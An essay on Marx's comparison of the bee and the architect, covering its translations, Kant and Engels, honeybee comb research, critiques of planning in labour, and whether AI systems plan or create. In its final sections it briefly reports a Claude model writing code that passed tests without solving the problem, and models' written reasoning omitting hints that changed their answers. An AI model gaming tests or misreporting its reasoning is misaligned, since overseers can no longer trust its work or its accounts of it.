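# Marx's bee and architect: imagination as the mark of human labour

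## What does the passage say, and why is it in Capital?

The comparison of the bee and the architect is a short passage in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), the study of capitalist production by the German philosopher and economist Karl Marx. Marx grants that a bee builds its wax cells well enough to shame many architects. But even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, has an idea of the building before starting work. Readers have long taken this as Marx's statement of what sets human work apart from the activity of animals. More recently, the passage has entered arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can plan, create or perform labour.

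### A pause in the argument

The passage has a narrower purpose in *Capital* than its later fame suggests. Just before it, in *Capital Volume One*, Marx describes a capitalist buying labour-power, the capacity to work, which a wage worker sells for a limited time. Labour is this capacity in use. Marx argues that making useful things has the same general character whether it is done for a capitalist or for anyone else. So before explaining where the profit comes from, he describes the labour process "independently of the particular form it assumes under given social conditions". By labour process he means purposeful work on materials, with instruments, to make a use-value, or useful thing.

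Marx divides this process into the work itself, the thing worked on and the instruments. The thing worked on may come straight from nature, like a fish or a tree in a virgin forest. If earlier labour has already changed it, like ore ready for washing, he calls it raw material. An instrument is anything the worker places between themselves and the thing worked on in order to act on it. Workers use the mechanical, physical and chemical properties of some things to make other things serve their aims. A thing's function in the process determines whether it is raw material, an instrument or both. Cattle that a farmer fattens, for example, are both raw material and an instrument for producing manure.

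Animals therefore appear in Marx's scheme mostly as instruments. He lists domesticated animals among the chief instruments of the earliest human history, along with worked stone, wood, bone and shell. He also concedes that some species use and make tools "in the germ", but he holds that toolmaking is characteristic of human labour and cites Benjamin Franklin's definition of man as a tool-making animal.

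Near the end of the description, Marx explains what it leaves out. We cannot tell from the taste of porridge who grew the oats, or from the bare labour process whether a slave-owner or a capitalist stands over the worker. He then returns to the capitalist and adds that under capitalism the worker is under the capitalist's control and the product belongs to the capitalist, like the wine fermenting in his cellar. Neither fact follows from the description of work as such, which is why Marx needed that description separately. His account of value and surplus-value comes in the next section of the chapter and depends on labour time, which he does not mention in the sentences on the bee. Whether an activity is labour is therefore a different question from whether it creates value, and the bee passage concerns the question about labour.

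### Three conditions

Marx begins with labour in the broadest sense. Human beings act on nature as one of its own forces, set "arms and legs, head and hands" in motion, and change themselves as they change their materials. The earliest human labour was instinctive, he writes, and an immeasurable stretch of time separates it from the labour of the worker who sells labour-power on the market. He sets it aside and presupposes "labour in a form that stamps it as exclusively human".

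That restriction matters in two ways. First, the contrast is partly between stages of human history, and the bee represents something humans once resembled. Second, Marx still calls the instinctive activity of early humans labour, so the conditions that follow define the form of labour that *Capital* analyses. An activity that doesn't meet them might still count as labour in Marx's loosest use of the word.

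Marx then turns to the spider, whose operations resemble a weaver's, and the bee. The worst architect differs from the best bee in that "the architect raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". Marx then generalises that every labour process ends in a result that already existed for the worker at its beginning. This is the condition of a prior plan, and it is fairly weak. The quality of the product doesn't matter, since the bee's may well be better, and the plan can be as poor as the worst architect's. The plan also need not be original, so a builder putting up the hundredth identical shed meets the condition.

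Human labour also requires a purpose. The worker changes the form of a material and also realises "a purpose of his own", which governs his method like a law. Someone making a chair, for example, cuts the legs to the same length because of what the chair is for. Once the worker has adopted a purpose, he has to submit his will to it.

The remaining condition is that this submission lasts. Marx writes that it is "no mere momentary act". The worker's will must stay in step with the purpose throughout the operation, which takes close attention, and the less the worker enjoys the job, the more attention it takes. Someone who pictures a table and then walks away has a prior plan but has done no labour. The remark about enjoyment also shows that Marx's description has to fit a bored worker in a spinning mill as well as an architect.

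Marx's account of labour fits that spinner less well when it comes to purpose. He says a few pages later that under capitalism the capitalist makes sure the work is done properly, and presumably the capitalist also decides what the mill will spin. This raises the question of how the spinner can be realising a purpose of their own. One answer is that workers adopt a purpose that someone else has set and hold themselves to it. Marx does not discuss this here because he has deliberately left out social relations. He says he did not need to show the worker in connection with other workers, since a human being on one side and nature on the other were enough. In this simplified picture the same person conceives the building and puts it up, although few architects do both.

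### What the translators added

English readers mostly know the sentence through the word "imagination". In the German text of Marx's *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals* (1928), a Berlin printing of the first volume, the builder has instead built the cell "in seinem Kopf", in his head, before building it in wax. Joseph Roy's French translation of the 1870s is especially important because Marx revised it himself. An annotated anthology, Cercle d'Etude des Marxismes' *Marx, à mesure* (2025), reprints the chapter in Roy's version. Samuel Moore translated the chapter for the English edition of 1887, and Ben Fowkes translated it again in 1976.

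| | German | French, revised by Marx | Moore, 1887 | Fowkes, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the builder builds first | "in seinem Kopf" (in his head) | "dans sa tête" (in his head) | "in imagination" | "in his mind" |
| Where the builder builds next | "in Wachs" (in wax) | "dans la ruche" (in the hive) | "in reality" | "in wax" |
| Where the result exists at the start | "in der Vorstellung des Arbeiters" (in the worker's idea) | "dans l'imagination du travailleur" (in the worker's imagination) | "in the imagination of the labourer" | already conceived by the worker |
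| The worker's purpose | "seinen Zweck, den er weiß" (his purpose, which he knows) | "son propre but, dont il a conscience" (his own purpose, of which he is conscious) | "a purpose of his own" | a purpose the worker is conscious of |

So "imagination" in the famous sentence is Moore's word. It has more basis in Marx's text in the next sentence, where it translates *Vorstellung*, a general German term for an idea or mental representation. Marx accepted "l'imagination" for *Vorstellung* in the French text, and Moore may have taken the word from there. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator and the supervisor of the English edition, reports in *Preface to the English Edition* (1886) that the translators referred to the French text in most of the difficult passages, but we can only guess whether this was one of them.

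The prior plan is in every version of the passage, but the translators changed its connotations. "In his head" covers a picture, a calculation, a memorised pattern or a rule of thumb, whereas "in imagination" suggests picturing and, to a modern reader, creativity. A reader who takes the passage as praise of the creative mind is relying on the English wording.

Moore's omissions seem to me-free readers of the German at least as important as the added word.

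Moore's omissions matter at least as much as the word he added. In the German, the worker *knows* his purpose, and the French and Fowkes's English both keep this. Moore dropped it, and with it the passage's plainest statement that the worker must be conscious of the aim. He also removed the wax. Marx's architect builds the bee's cell in wax, the bee's own material, so that the two differ only in what comes before the building.

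Moore took similar liberties elsewhere in the section. DeLong (2025), in *A Note*, quotes the porridge sentence from Paul Reitter's 2024 English translation. Reitter keeps Marx's reference to the taste of wheat, which Moore changed to porridge and oats. Reitter also has Cincinnatus, the Roman statesman who farmed his own land, tilling "his couple of jugera" (a Roman measure of land), where Moore has "his modest farm". The change to oats doesn't affect Marx's argument, so the missing knowledge of purpose is a bigger loss.

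The labour process is in chapter 5 of *Karl Marx Friedrich Engels Werke*, the standard German edition. In English it is in chapter 7, *The Labour-Process and the Process of Producing Surplus-Value*, because the three sections of the German chapter 4 became chapters 4, 5 and 6. Roy's French version already had this numbering. The German chapter 24 was also split, into seven chapters, so the English edition has 33 chapters and the German has 25. In his preface, Engels doesn't explain the change.

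### Kant's bees

Marx cites nobody for the comparison, but it has a close precedent in section 43 of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant distinguishes art, in the wide sense of skilled making, from nature. He reserves the word "art" for "production through freedom", meaning production by a will that acts on reasons. He says people like to call bees' regular wax cells a work of art, but only by analogy. Once they notice that the bees don't build the cells through rational deliberation, they call them a product of instinct and credit the art to the bees' Creator.

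Kant then adds a complication that Marx does not. A person who finds a piece of shaped wood in a bog calls it art because its maker had a purpose in mind. More loosely, people see art wherever a representation of the thing must have preceded the thing itself, "as even in the case of the bees", although the cause could not have *thought* its effect. Kant thus seems to allow bees some kind of prior representation, but on his account they lack deliberation. His German word for representation, *Vorstellung*, is the one Marx uses for the worker's idea of the result. If Kant is right, a prior representation alone does not distinguish the architect from the bee, and much of the distinction must depend on the clause that Moore left out, about a purpose the worker knows.

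The same section of Kant contains a second parallel with Marx. Kant contrasts free art, which is like play and pleasant in itself, with handicraft, which is unpleasant and attracts people only through its effect, such as the wage. Marx likewise relates the attention that work demands to how far workers enjoy it as the play of their own powers. Two parallels in so short a passage make it plausible that Marx borrowed from Kant, though bees were a familiar example that he could have met in many places.

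### Animals in Marx's early manuscripts and in Engels

Marx had compared human and animal production long before *Capital*, in the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, which he left unpublished. There he says that animals produce, since bees, beavers and ants build nests and dwellings. He distinguishes human production mainly by its range. An animal makes what it or its young immediately need, and builds to the standard of its own species. Humans produce universally. They make things even when they have no physical need for them, can work to the standard of any species, and shape things by the laws of beauty. Marx connects this with consciousness, since humans can make their own activity an object of will, but he does not mention a plan that precedes the work.

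The same creature can therefore meet the standard in one text and not the other. An animal that pictured its one kind of nest before building it would have the prior plan described in *Capital* but would not produce universally. Nor would making a wide range of things show, by itself, that a maker had any result in view at the start.

Engels credited animals with more than Marx did. His essay "The Part Played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man", which he drafted in 1876 and never finished, is mainly about how labour formed the human body and human society. In lines that the Marx-Engels-Stiftung (2021), a German foundation, quotes, Engels calls the hand both the organ of labour and its product, and traces language to the needs of people working together. He also says that he does not wish to deny that animals can act in a planned and premeditated way. He finds the beginnings of planned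 action wherever living matter reacts to stimuli, and gives the example of a hunted fox that uses its knowledge of the ground to escape.

Engels distinguishes humans from animals by what human planning achieves. Animals change their surroundings mostly by their presence, while humans make nature serve their ends. But he is wary of boasting about this. People who cleared forests for farmland in Mesopotamia and Greece got the fields they had planned, but they did not foresee that they were helping to ruin the land. A prior plan in Marx's sense covers only the intended result.

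Engels's example of the fox is compatible with Marx's claim about bees, which Marx treats as creatures of instinct, but it is harder to reconcile with his phrase "exclusively human". Marx allowed animals the germ of tool use, and Engels makes much the same allowance for planning. If Engels is correct, a prior plan cannot be what makes labour exclusively human. That claim would have to rest on Marx's other criteria, that workers know the purpose as their own and keep their will directed towards it until the job is done.

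## Do bees and architects work as Marx says?

Marx claims that bees build without an idea of the result and that architects begin with one. He offers evidence for neither claim. Biologists have since tested the claim about bees in some detail, and even writers who accept most of Marx's economics have objected to the one about architects.

### How a comb can form without a plan

A honeycomb is a double-sided sheet of hexagonal wax cells. Hundreds of worker bees build it, each adding specks of wax and often continuing a cell that another bee began. No bee directs the others, and the queen has no part in the design.

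Cottrell, Cockshott and colleagues (2007), in *Information, Work and Value*, a book that combines Marx's economics with information theory, explain how such a crowd could manage without a picture of the comb. A bee arriving at the comb might follow rules like these:

1. If the cell is deep enough to crawl into, add no more wax.
2. If it is too shallow but has well-formed walls, make them higher.
3. If it is only a base, and narrower than your own body, widen it.
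4. Otherwise, start the walls.

Each bee follows rules that refer only to the cell in front of it. One bee finds a narrow base and widens it. The next finds a base of the right width and starts the walls, and later bees raise them until the cell is deep enough. What earlier bees have built prompts the next step. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy.

The list is only a sketch. Under the third rule, a bee measures with her own body, but the same workers also build cells 20 to 30% wider for drones, the male bees. The rules also leave out where a new cell goes and why it has six sides. Even if simple rules produce the right pattern, they may not be the ones bees follow. *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* (Gallo and Chittka, 2018) compares assuming that they are to photographing a piece of medieval embroidery and claiming to know how it was made. Its example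 is a theory that bees build round tubes and the warm wax then flows into hexagons, much as soap bubbles do when they press together. Thermal imaging later showed that the wax never gets hot enough to do this.

Experiments with three colonies in southern England have filled some of these gaps. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees*, pressed shallow pits into sheets of wax and put them in hives. The bees built around the pits. Across 233 pits, the new walls followed an average of 142 degrees of the rim, compared with 92 degrees for imaginary pits that software placed at random. Between two neighbouring pits, the bees built a wall that was on average within 10 degrees of the predicted direction. In a growing comb, similar hollows form at the edge where two cells meet, which is where the next cell has to go.

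Honeycomb cells seem to get their six sides from the way bees share out space. The cells start out roughly round. Where three meet, dividing the 360 degrees around that point equally gives each a corner of 120 degrees, as in a regular hexagon. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space* that two cells built against a straight barrier should have right-angled corners, since they have only 180 degrees to share. The larger of the two corners averaged 95 degrees. Where the bees had worn away a wax barrier and built a third cell on the other side, the corners averaged 124 degrees. These results are easy to explain if bees on either side of a wall even out the space between them, but not if each bee is trying to build a hexagon.

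It also suggests that bees save wax without aiming to. The saving is smaller than people often suppose. If each cell has an area of 1 and each shared wall is counted once, a grid of squares needs a wall length of 2 per cell and a grid of hexagons needs about 1.86, or 7% less. Cottrell and colleagues give a much larger figure because they compare a square and a hexagon with sides of equal length, and that hexagon has more than two and a half times the area of the square.

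### Do bees look ahead?

Joining pieces of comb is harder than extending one, because a colony starts building in several places at once and the pieces rarely line up when they meet. To see how bees cope, Smith, Napp and Petersen (2021), in *Imperfect comb construction reveals the architectural abilities of honeybees*, measured the irregular cells in natural combs. According to Ramanujan (2021), in *Engineers may learn from bees for optimal honeycomb designs*, they gave 12 colonies frames without the usual wax and wire guides and photographed the combs at the end of the season. Scientific American's *The Surprising Architecture in Bees' Honeycombs* puts the sample at 19,000 cells, but a commentary published with the study puts it at more than 12,000.

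The bees bridged the gaps with five-sided and seven-sided cells, often in pairs or triplets. They built cells of intermediate size to move gradually from worker cells to drone cells. A computer model that could optimise a whole junction at once did little better than the bees. Smith and colleagues conclude that the workers anticipate building problems, and Petersen says the gradual changes suggest the bees are thinking ahead.

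But the researchers measured finished combs, so they could not see how the bees arrived at these solutions. *Stigmergy versus behavioral flexibility and planning in honeybee comb construction*, the commentary by Gallo and Chittka, shows that a bee can build an intermediate cell without foresight. If three of the cell's walls already belong to worker cells and the bee adds three drone-sized walls, the cell will be intermediate in size. Most of the irregular cells also lay within 15 to 20 millimetres of a join, where a bee can touch the comb on both sides of the join at once.

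Later work favours the local explanation. Golnar Gharooni Fard and colleagues printed frames with patches of hexagons tilted or shifted relative to one another, and let bees in 10 hives fill the gaps. Physics Today's *How do honeybees handle geometric frustration?* (2022) reports that a model based on interactions between cells and their surroundings matched the resulting patterns. The warning about embroidery applies to this model too.

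Gallo and colleagues provided stronger evidence in a 2026 study by photographing the same joins at two stages. When two pieces of comb had just met, the cells along the join were very uneven. After another 8 to 12 hours of building, the variance of the corner angles within 350 of these cells had fallen by about half. Some of the smoothness that looks like foresight in a finished comb therefore comes from repair.

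Bees can also adapt to foundations that don't suit them. Gharooni-Fard, Kavaraganahalli Prasanna and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes*, offered them printed cells with three quarters of the normal area. The bees covered 24% of these and built cells of nearly normal size over the rest. They would have to cover almost exactly that share to restore the usual size, but this doesn't show that they worked it out in advance, because bees that kept building cells of about the usual size and covered the leftover ones would get much the same result.

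The best evidence that bees look ahead is more than two centuries old. The Swiss entomologist François Huber noticed that bees avoid attaching comb to glass. When he gave a hive a glass roof, they built upwards from the floor. When the roof and floor were both glass, they built sideways from a wooden wall towards the opposite one. Huber then covered the opposite wall with glass while the comb was still some way off. The bees turned the comb by 90 degrees before reaching the glass and headed for a wooden surface. To make the bend, they built cells two to three times wider on the outside of the curve than on the inside. Huber repeated the experiment several times, with the same result.

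Gallo and Chittka estimate that the glass was at least 5 centimetres from the comb, or half a day's building. No bee's ancestors can have met this problem, so an instinct for it is unlikely. The bees may have learned to avoid glass, but they would still have had to find out that the comb was heading for it. Perhaps scouts felt the glass and somehow passed the information on. Gallo and Chittka suggest that bees may have a "master plan" of the comb, and they want the experiments repeated with a record of what each bee does.

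Marx's plan has to exist before the work begins, whereas Huber's bees changed course halfway through, after he had changed the hive. If his report is right, they took account of a surface that the comb had not yet reached, which is more than the rule list allows. A picture of the finished comb is only one possible explanation for this flexible response. There is now fairly good evidence that bees need no plan to build cells or join combs. How they steer a whole comb is unknown, and Gallo and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

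Marx's word "instinct" needs more correction than his claim about planning. Bees raised in plastic cells, without contact with normal comb, later built hexagonal cells of very uneven size in odd arrangements, while bees that had spent time with normal comb or experienced workers built properly. So comb building is partly learned, although learning to build a cell is not the same as having an idea of the comb.

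Marx's claim is harder to defend for other animals. Renaud and Cockshott (2016), in *Humans, Robots and Values*, describe experiments in which researchers put a spider on top of one pencil and its prey on another, and the spider worked out a route between them. They treat this as evidence against Marx's example of the spider and the weaver. But finding a route to prey is a different task from building a web, and they cite no experiment showing that a spider has an idea of its web before it starts building. The result does suggest that an animal with a small brain can plan. Cottrell and colleagues also mention wolves, which approach their prey with cunning, and ask why anyone should deny that a wolf has the meal in mind. So the bee was a fairly safe example for Marx, but it can't represent animals in general.

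### Architects draw and builders build

Cottrell and colleagues think the architect is an even weaker example than the bee, because architects draw plans but rarely build anything themselves. Builders put up the building. They accuse Marx of overlooking this class division, which he would normally have been the first to notice.

Marx is describing labour in general, and he deliberately leaves out the worker's relations to other workers. The objection would be serious if he were describing the architectural profession, but his architect stands for anyone who makes something, and a carpenter making a table would have served as well. Marx also discusses the division between mental and manual work in chapter 16 of *Capital*, where he writes that the labour process at first unites the work of head and hand, and that later they "part company and even become deadly foes".

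Marx's claim does need clarifying in light of the objection, because he says that the result exists beforehand in the worker's own idea, and few workers on a building site could describe the whole building. But a bricklayer knows what the finished wall should be like and can see when it is going wrong. Each worker can therefore have a prior plan for their own part of the job without having one for the whole building. This makes the bricklayer look a little more like a bee, since both can help build something without having the whole of it in mind.

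A related objection is that the plan of an office block exists on paper, not in the minds of its builders. Cottrell and colleagues count such material plans among the things that really are unique to humans. Bees can tell one another where flowers are by dancing, but the message is gone once the dance is over. A drawing lasts and can coordinate people who never meet. Renaud and Cockshott add that humans can debate their plans as well as record them.

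This doesn't refute Marx's claim either. A builder has to read a drawing to use it, which means forming some idea of what to build, and somebody had to make the drawing. Paper lets people carry out plans too big for one person to remember, which Marx's sentence leaves out, but it adds to the ideas in their heads rather than replacing them.

### Does the plan come before the drawing?

Cottrell and colleagues doubt that many architects have a drawing in mind before putting pen to paper. Someone defending Marx might say that they do, and that the drawing is the architect's real product. In Cottrell and colleagues' account, an architect starts with a broad outline, puts some of it on paper, and works out the details by responding to what is already drawn. An architect sketching a school, for example, might draw the classrooms, see that the corridor between them is too dark, and add a courtyard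 that wasn't planned. They compare this process to bees responding to wax that other bees have already shaped.

In "The architect and the bee" (1983), the anthropologist Tim Ingold starts from Marx's passage and asks in what sense animals work. He distinguishes acting with a purpose from carrying out a plan made beforehand. People do many things on purpose without picturing them first, such as keeping up their end of a conversation. So an animal without a plan isn't necessarily acting blindly, and having a plan is not what makes human work purposeful.

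Ingold later went further in *The Perception of the Environment* (2000). He grants that a basket weaver starts with a fairly clear idea of the basket, but argues that its actual form comes from the weaver's repeated movements and the way the material bends and resists, not from that idea. If this is right, makers don't simply copy a finished mental design onto a passive material, even when they have one.

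These arguments show that Marx was wrong about architects and basket weavers, and probably about most skilled work, if he meant that the complete result exists in the worker's mind at the start. On a weaker reading, which fits everything in the passage, the worker needs only some idea of the work's purpose and a rough idea of the result. The architect of the school has both before drawing a line, and so does Ingold's weaver before starting to weave.

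Animals can meet the weaker reading more easily. Cottrell and colleagues define a goal as a representation of a state of affairs that doesn't yet exist, together with a motivation to bring it about. A wolf stalking a caribou plausibly has a goal in this sense. They think even bees follow simple goals, though the wax experiments give little reason to suppose that a bee building a cell represents anything beyond what it can feel. If the prior plan need only be a rough aim, having one doesn't separate humans from all other animals, and the difference depends more on how workers use the aim. Bees correct misplaced wax, but nobody has observed them reconsidering the purpose of a comb. The architect can compare the sketch with the purpose of the school, throw it away and start again, or argue to the client that the school needs fewer classrooms.

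### Conception and execution

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) suggests a different way to understand the fact that architects don't lay bricks. Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, quotes Marx's passage near the beginning of the book and draws a consequence that Marx doesn't state there. People can form the idea of a result before making it, so conception and execution can be divided between different people. A spider can't hand its spinning over to another spider, because its urge to spin and its spinning belong together.

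Bees pass work to one another all the time, since any worker can continue a half-built cell, but no bee designs a cell for another to build. Cottrell and colleagues make the same point about insects in general, which may have specialised castes but have no division between those who give orders and those who follow them. Cottrell and colleagues present the human division as something Marx missed, but Braverman had already derived it from Marx's own sentence, and his is the better reading. An architect can work without ever touching a brick only because conception can come before execution.

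Braverman thinks this possibility is also a danger to workers. In a craft workshop, the same person often decides how to do a job and then does it. Braverman argues that capitalist managers set out to separate the deciding from the doing, because workers who understand the whole process can set their own pace and are harder to replace. His main example is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor wanted managers to collect the knowledge that workers had built up, move the planning into a separate office and give each worker detailed instructions. In Taylor's best-known story, a labourer he calls Schmidt lifts and rests exactly when a supervisor tells him to, and so loads about 47 tons of pig iron a day instead of the usual amount of about 12.

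Braverman prefers to speak of conception and execution rather than mental and manual labour, because managers can divide office work in the same way. A clerk who fills in forms according to a fixed procedure works with their head but decides very little. When work is divided like this, the plan and the purpose in Marx's conditions come mainly from the planning office, while the worker still has to supply the sustained attention. Schmidt's work is human labour by Marx's description, but Schmidt has little say in the plan, which Marx used to distinguish the architect from the bee.

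The separation is never complete, though, because a planning office can't foresee every detail of a job. Cottrell and colleagues make the same point about architects when they describe drawing. Builders may find a pipe where the drawing shows a beam, and then have to work out what the designer would have wanted. Workers in dispute with an employer sometimes exploit this by working to rule, following their instructions exactly and doing nothing more. Output usually falls, because the planners had relied on the workers to fill in what the instructions left out.

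## Do AI systems plan and create as the architect does?

In the 1970s employers began putting computers into drawing offices, which changed the work of the people who conceive designs. In *Architect or Bee?* (1980), Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist at the British firm Lucas Aerospace, asked how this was affecting them. The title comes from Marx's passage, which Orlando Hill quotes at the start of a review of the 2015 edition.

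Cooley thought that computer-aided design could let many more people take part in decisions about a building, but he argued that it did the opposite when employers controlled it. It broke design into fragments, so designers lost sight of the whole, and whatever the system could measure took priority over their judgement. For example, a program might find the cheapest roof for a reading room without accounting for whether people would like sitting under it.

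He contrasted this with what his colleagues at Lucas did when they faced redundancy. They asked what else their skills and factories could produce, and designed a vehicle for children with spina bifida and a portable life-support system for ambulances. As Hill puts it, they had the chance to be architects and not just bees. They chose what the products were for as well as how to make them. Some of the designs never went into production.

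Cooley sees the computer as an instrument whose users risk becoming bees. More recent writers ask whether the computer itself could be the architect.

### A machine with imagination

A draft called "Perfect Machines", apparently by the media scholar Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, uses Marx's passage to argue that a machine could plan and create as the architect does. According to the draft, Marx requires imagination, and some programs already show it, but only in narrow fields. A machine that could imagine results across all kinds of work would therefore pass Marx's test.

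Khreiche reports in *Book Review* (2020) that Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff use machine learning and studies of animals to challenge Marx's humanist assumptions in "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", a chapter of *Inhuman Power* (2019). They also prefer to call a machine about as capable as humans across all kinds of task "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) rather than "human-level" intelligence, a term they think brings in assumptions about human nature.

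AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has been cited as an example of machine creativity. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever play. The program had estimated the chance of a human making that move at about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it used both to search through possible continuations before placing a stone. It worked out positions that didn't yet exist on the board, so it had a prior plan of a kind. Move 37 was original, but that doesn't make it better evidence of planning than a dull move found by the same search, because Marx's worst architect need not be original.

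The draft's picture of AI is out of date. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues first presented some of the book's ideas in April 2017, and Khreiche mentions only 45 AGI projects worldwide, a small part of the industry. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* says the book measures intelligence by how widely and quickly a machine can generalise from limited information. AlphaGo did badly on breadth because it could only play Go. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, can now write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, and people use them as agents to carry out long tasks. Their abilities are still uneven, but narrowness is no longer the obvious objection.

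But AlphaGo's success does not show that language models plan. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complains that the term lumps together unrelated technologies, including Go programs and text generators. Engineers built search into AlphaGo but don't build it into ordinary language models, so if a language model plans, it must have learned to do so in training.

### Choosing the rhyme first

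A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each depends on the text so far. This looks like how bees build, with each step prompting the next and no idea of the whole.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku works like this. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the network's activity down into "features", patterns that tend to go with a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme.

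They then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme. They repeated the experiment on 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It also changed the earlier words to lead up to the new ending.

This meets Marx's undemanding standard for a prior plan, though only for one line of verse. The researchers warn that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) raises the more basic objection that research of this kind treats statistical abstractions as if they were concrete things. That is a fair warning about the labels, since the researchers themselves named the pattern of activity "rabbit". But the experiment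 doesn't depend on the name. Changing the pattern changed the line, so something in the network was influencing the last word before the model wrote the first.

Not every model plans its rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised on the poetry task and switched between planning and improvising when writing code. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared Qwen models of different sizes. It counted something as a plan only if it caused a later word and shaped the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". Larger models were better at this kind of planning, but even they seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

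So the comparison with bees fits some models and tasks better than others. These experiments used fairly small or old models, and they don't show how far ahead the best models of late 2026 plan internally.

Many agents also write out a plan before they start, which can serve the same purpose as a builder's drawing if the agent actually uses it. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. The rhyme experiment is therefore better evidence than a written plan, even though the plan it found is much smaller.

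### New ideas and first attempts

Many defenders of human creativity require a new idea, although Marx's conditions don't. *Marxism in the Age of AI* (Villarreal, 2026) quotes a 2025 *n+1* editorial that dismisses AI text as a recombination of whatever the system was trained on. Recent mathematics makes it hard to argue on this basis that models can't produce anything new.

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had long wanted a method of finding it whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. They had known one that relies on random choices since the 1990s, and had come very close without randomness. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method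 that meets this goal without random choices.

The main ideas came from OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. In a statement reported in computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), the three researchers call these ideas "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. In this case the model did most of the conceiving, although people had set the problem decades earlier.

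Villarreal concedes that AI's mathematical results have mostly come from using known techniques where nobody had tried them. But much good human mathematics is done the same way. If recombination can produce an algorithm that specialists had sought for decades, calling it recombination doesn't rule out creativity.

Models look much less impressive in some other kinds of research. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, scored 65% on average.

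The difference may arise because mathematics gives a model a clear way to find out that an idea has failed, while it takes judgement to notice that an accurate research report has missed the point. The architect of the school avoids relying on first attempts by comparing a sketch with the school's purpose and starting again. But Marx's comparison includes the *worst* architect, who may well build the first thing that comes to mind. Epoch AI's results show that models are often poor at criticising their own work, but they could still have a plan.

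### Whose purpose?

Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026) describes a job that people and a model divided differently. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner created it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. The job was to translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. It took one engineer, supervising Claude, 11 days.

People set the goal. They also supplied much of the plan, because the old program already fixed most of what the new one had to do. But there was still plenty to decide, because Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects many ways of handling memory that Zig allows, so a line-by-line translation often won't work. The job averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. At that speed, one engineer can't have made most of the detailed decisions or read the code closely, and must have relied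 heavily on automatic checks. Claude therefore did a good deal of planning within the plan people had given it.

Marx also requires "a purpose of his own". A worker in a spinning mill can adopt a purpose that someone else has set, so Claude does not fail this requirement just because someone else chose its goal. The question is whether a model can adopt such a purpose too.

Morley (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues from a Marxist position that AI isn't conscious. Morley doesn't mention Marx's bee, but his argument bears directly on Marx's condition of purpose. In his view, human thought grows out of practical activity that meets human needs, whereas AI looks for patterns without understanding "the real purpose of the task". One of his examples is an image generator that could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut, though later models can draw both.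 Another is a superhuman Go program that amateurs have beaten with tricks that would fail against almost any human player. He says the program was AlphaGo, but it was KataGo, a later program. The example still supports his claim that a system can be very good at a task without understanding it in general.

Programming provides a closer test. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) that the model sometimes wrote code that produced the particular answers a test required without solving the underlying problem. This is much like what Morley describes, because the model passed the test without serving the test's purpose. But that doesn't prove the model had no idea of the purpose. Workers who work to rule also follow the letter of their instructions, even though they know what their employer wants.

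Nieto's *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* locates the purpose mainly in the user. It draws on Marx's early manuscripts, without quoting the bee passage, and on the sociologist Elena Esposito's view that language models take part in communication without understanding it. Nieto treats the user's prompt as "a new locus of intention" and holds that the user decides what the output means, but accepts that the model also shapes what the user ends up expressing. This is a good description of someone who asks for a paragraph and then edits it. It fits the Bun job less well, because the prompts can't have covered most of the decisions the work required.

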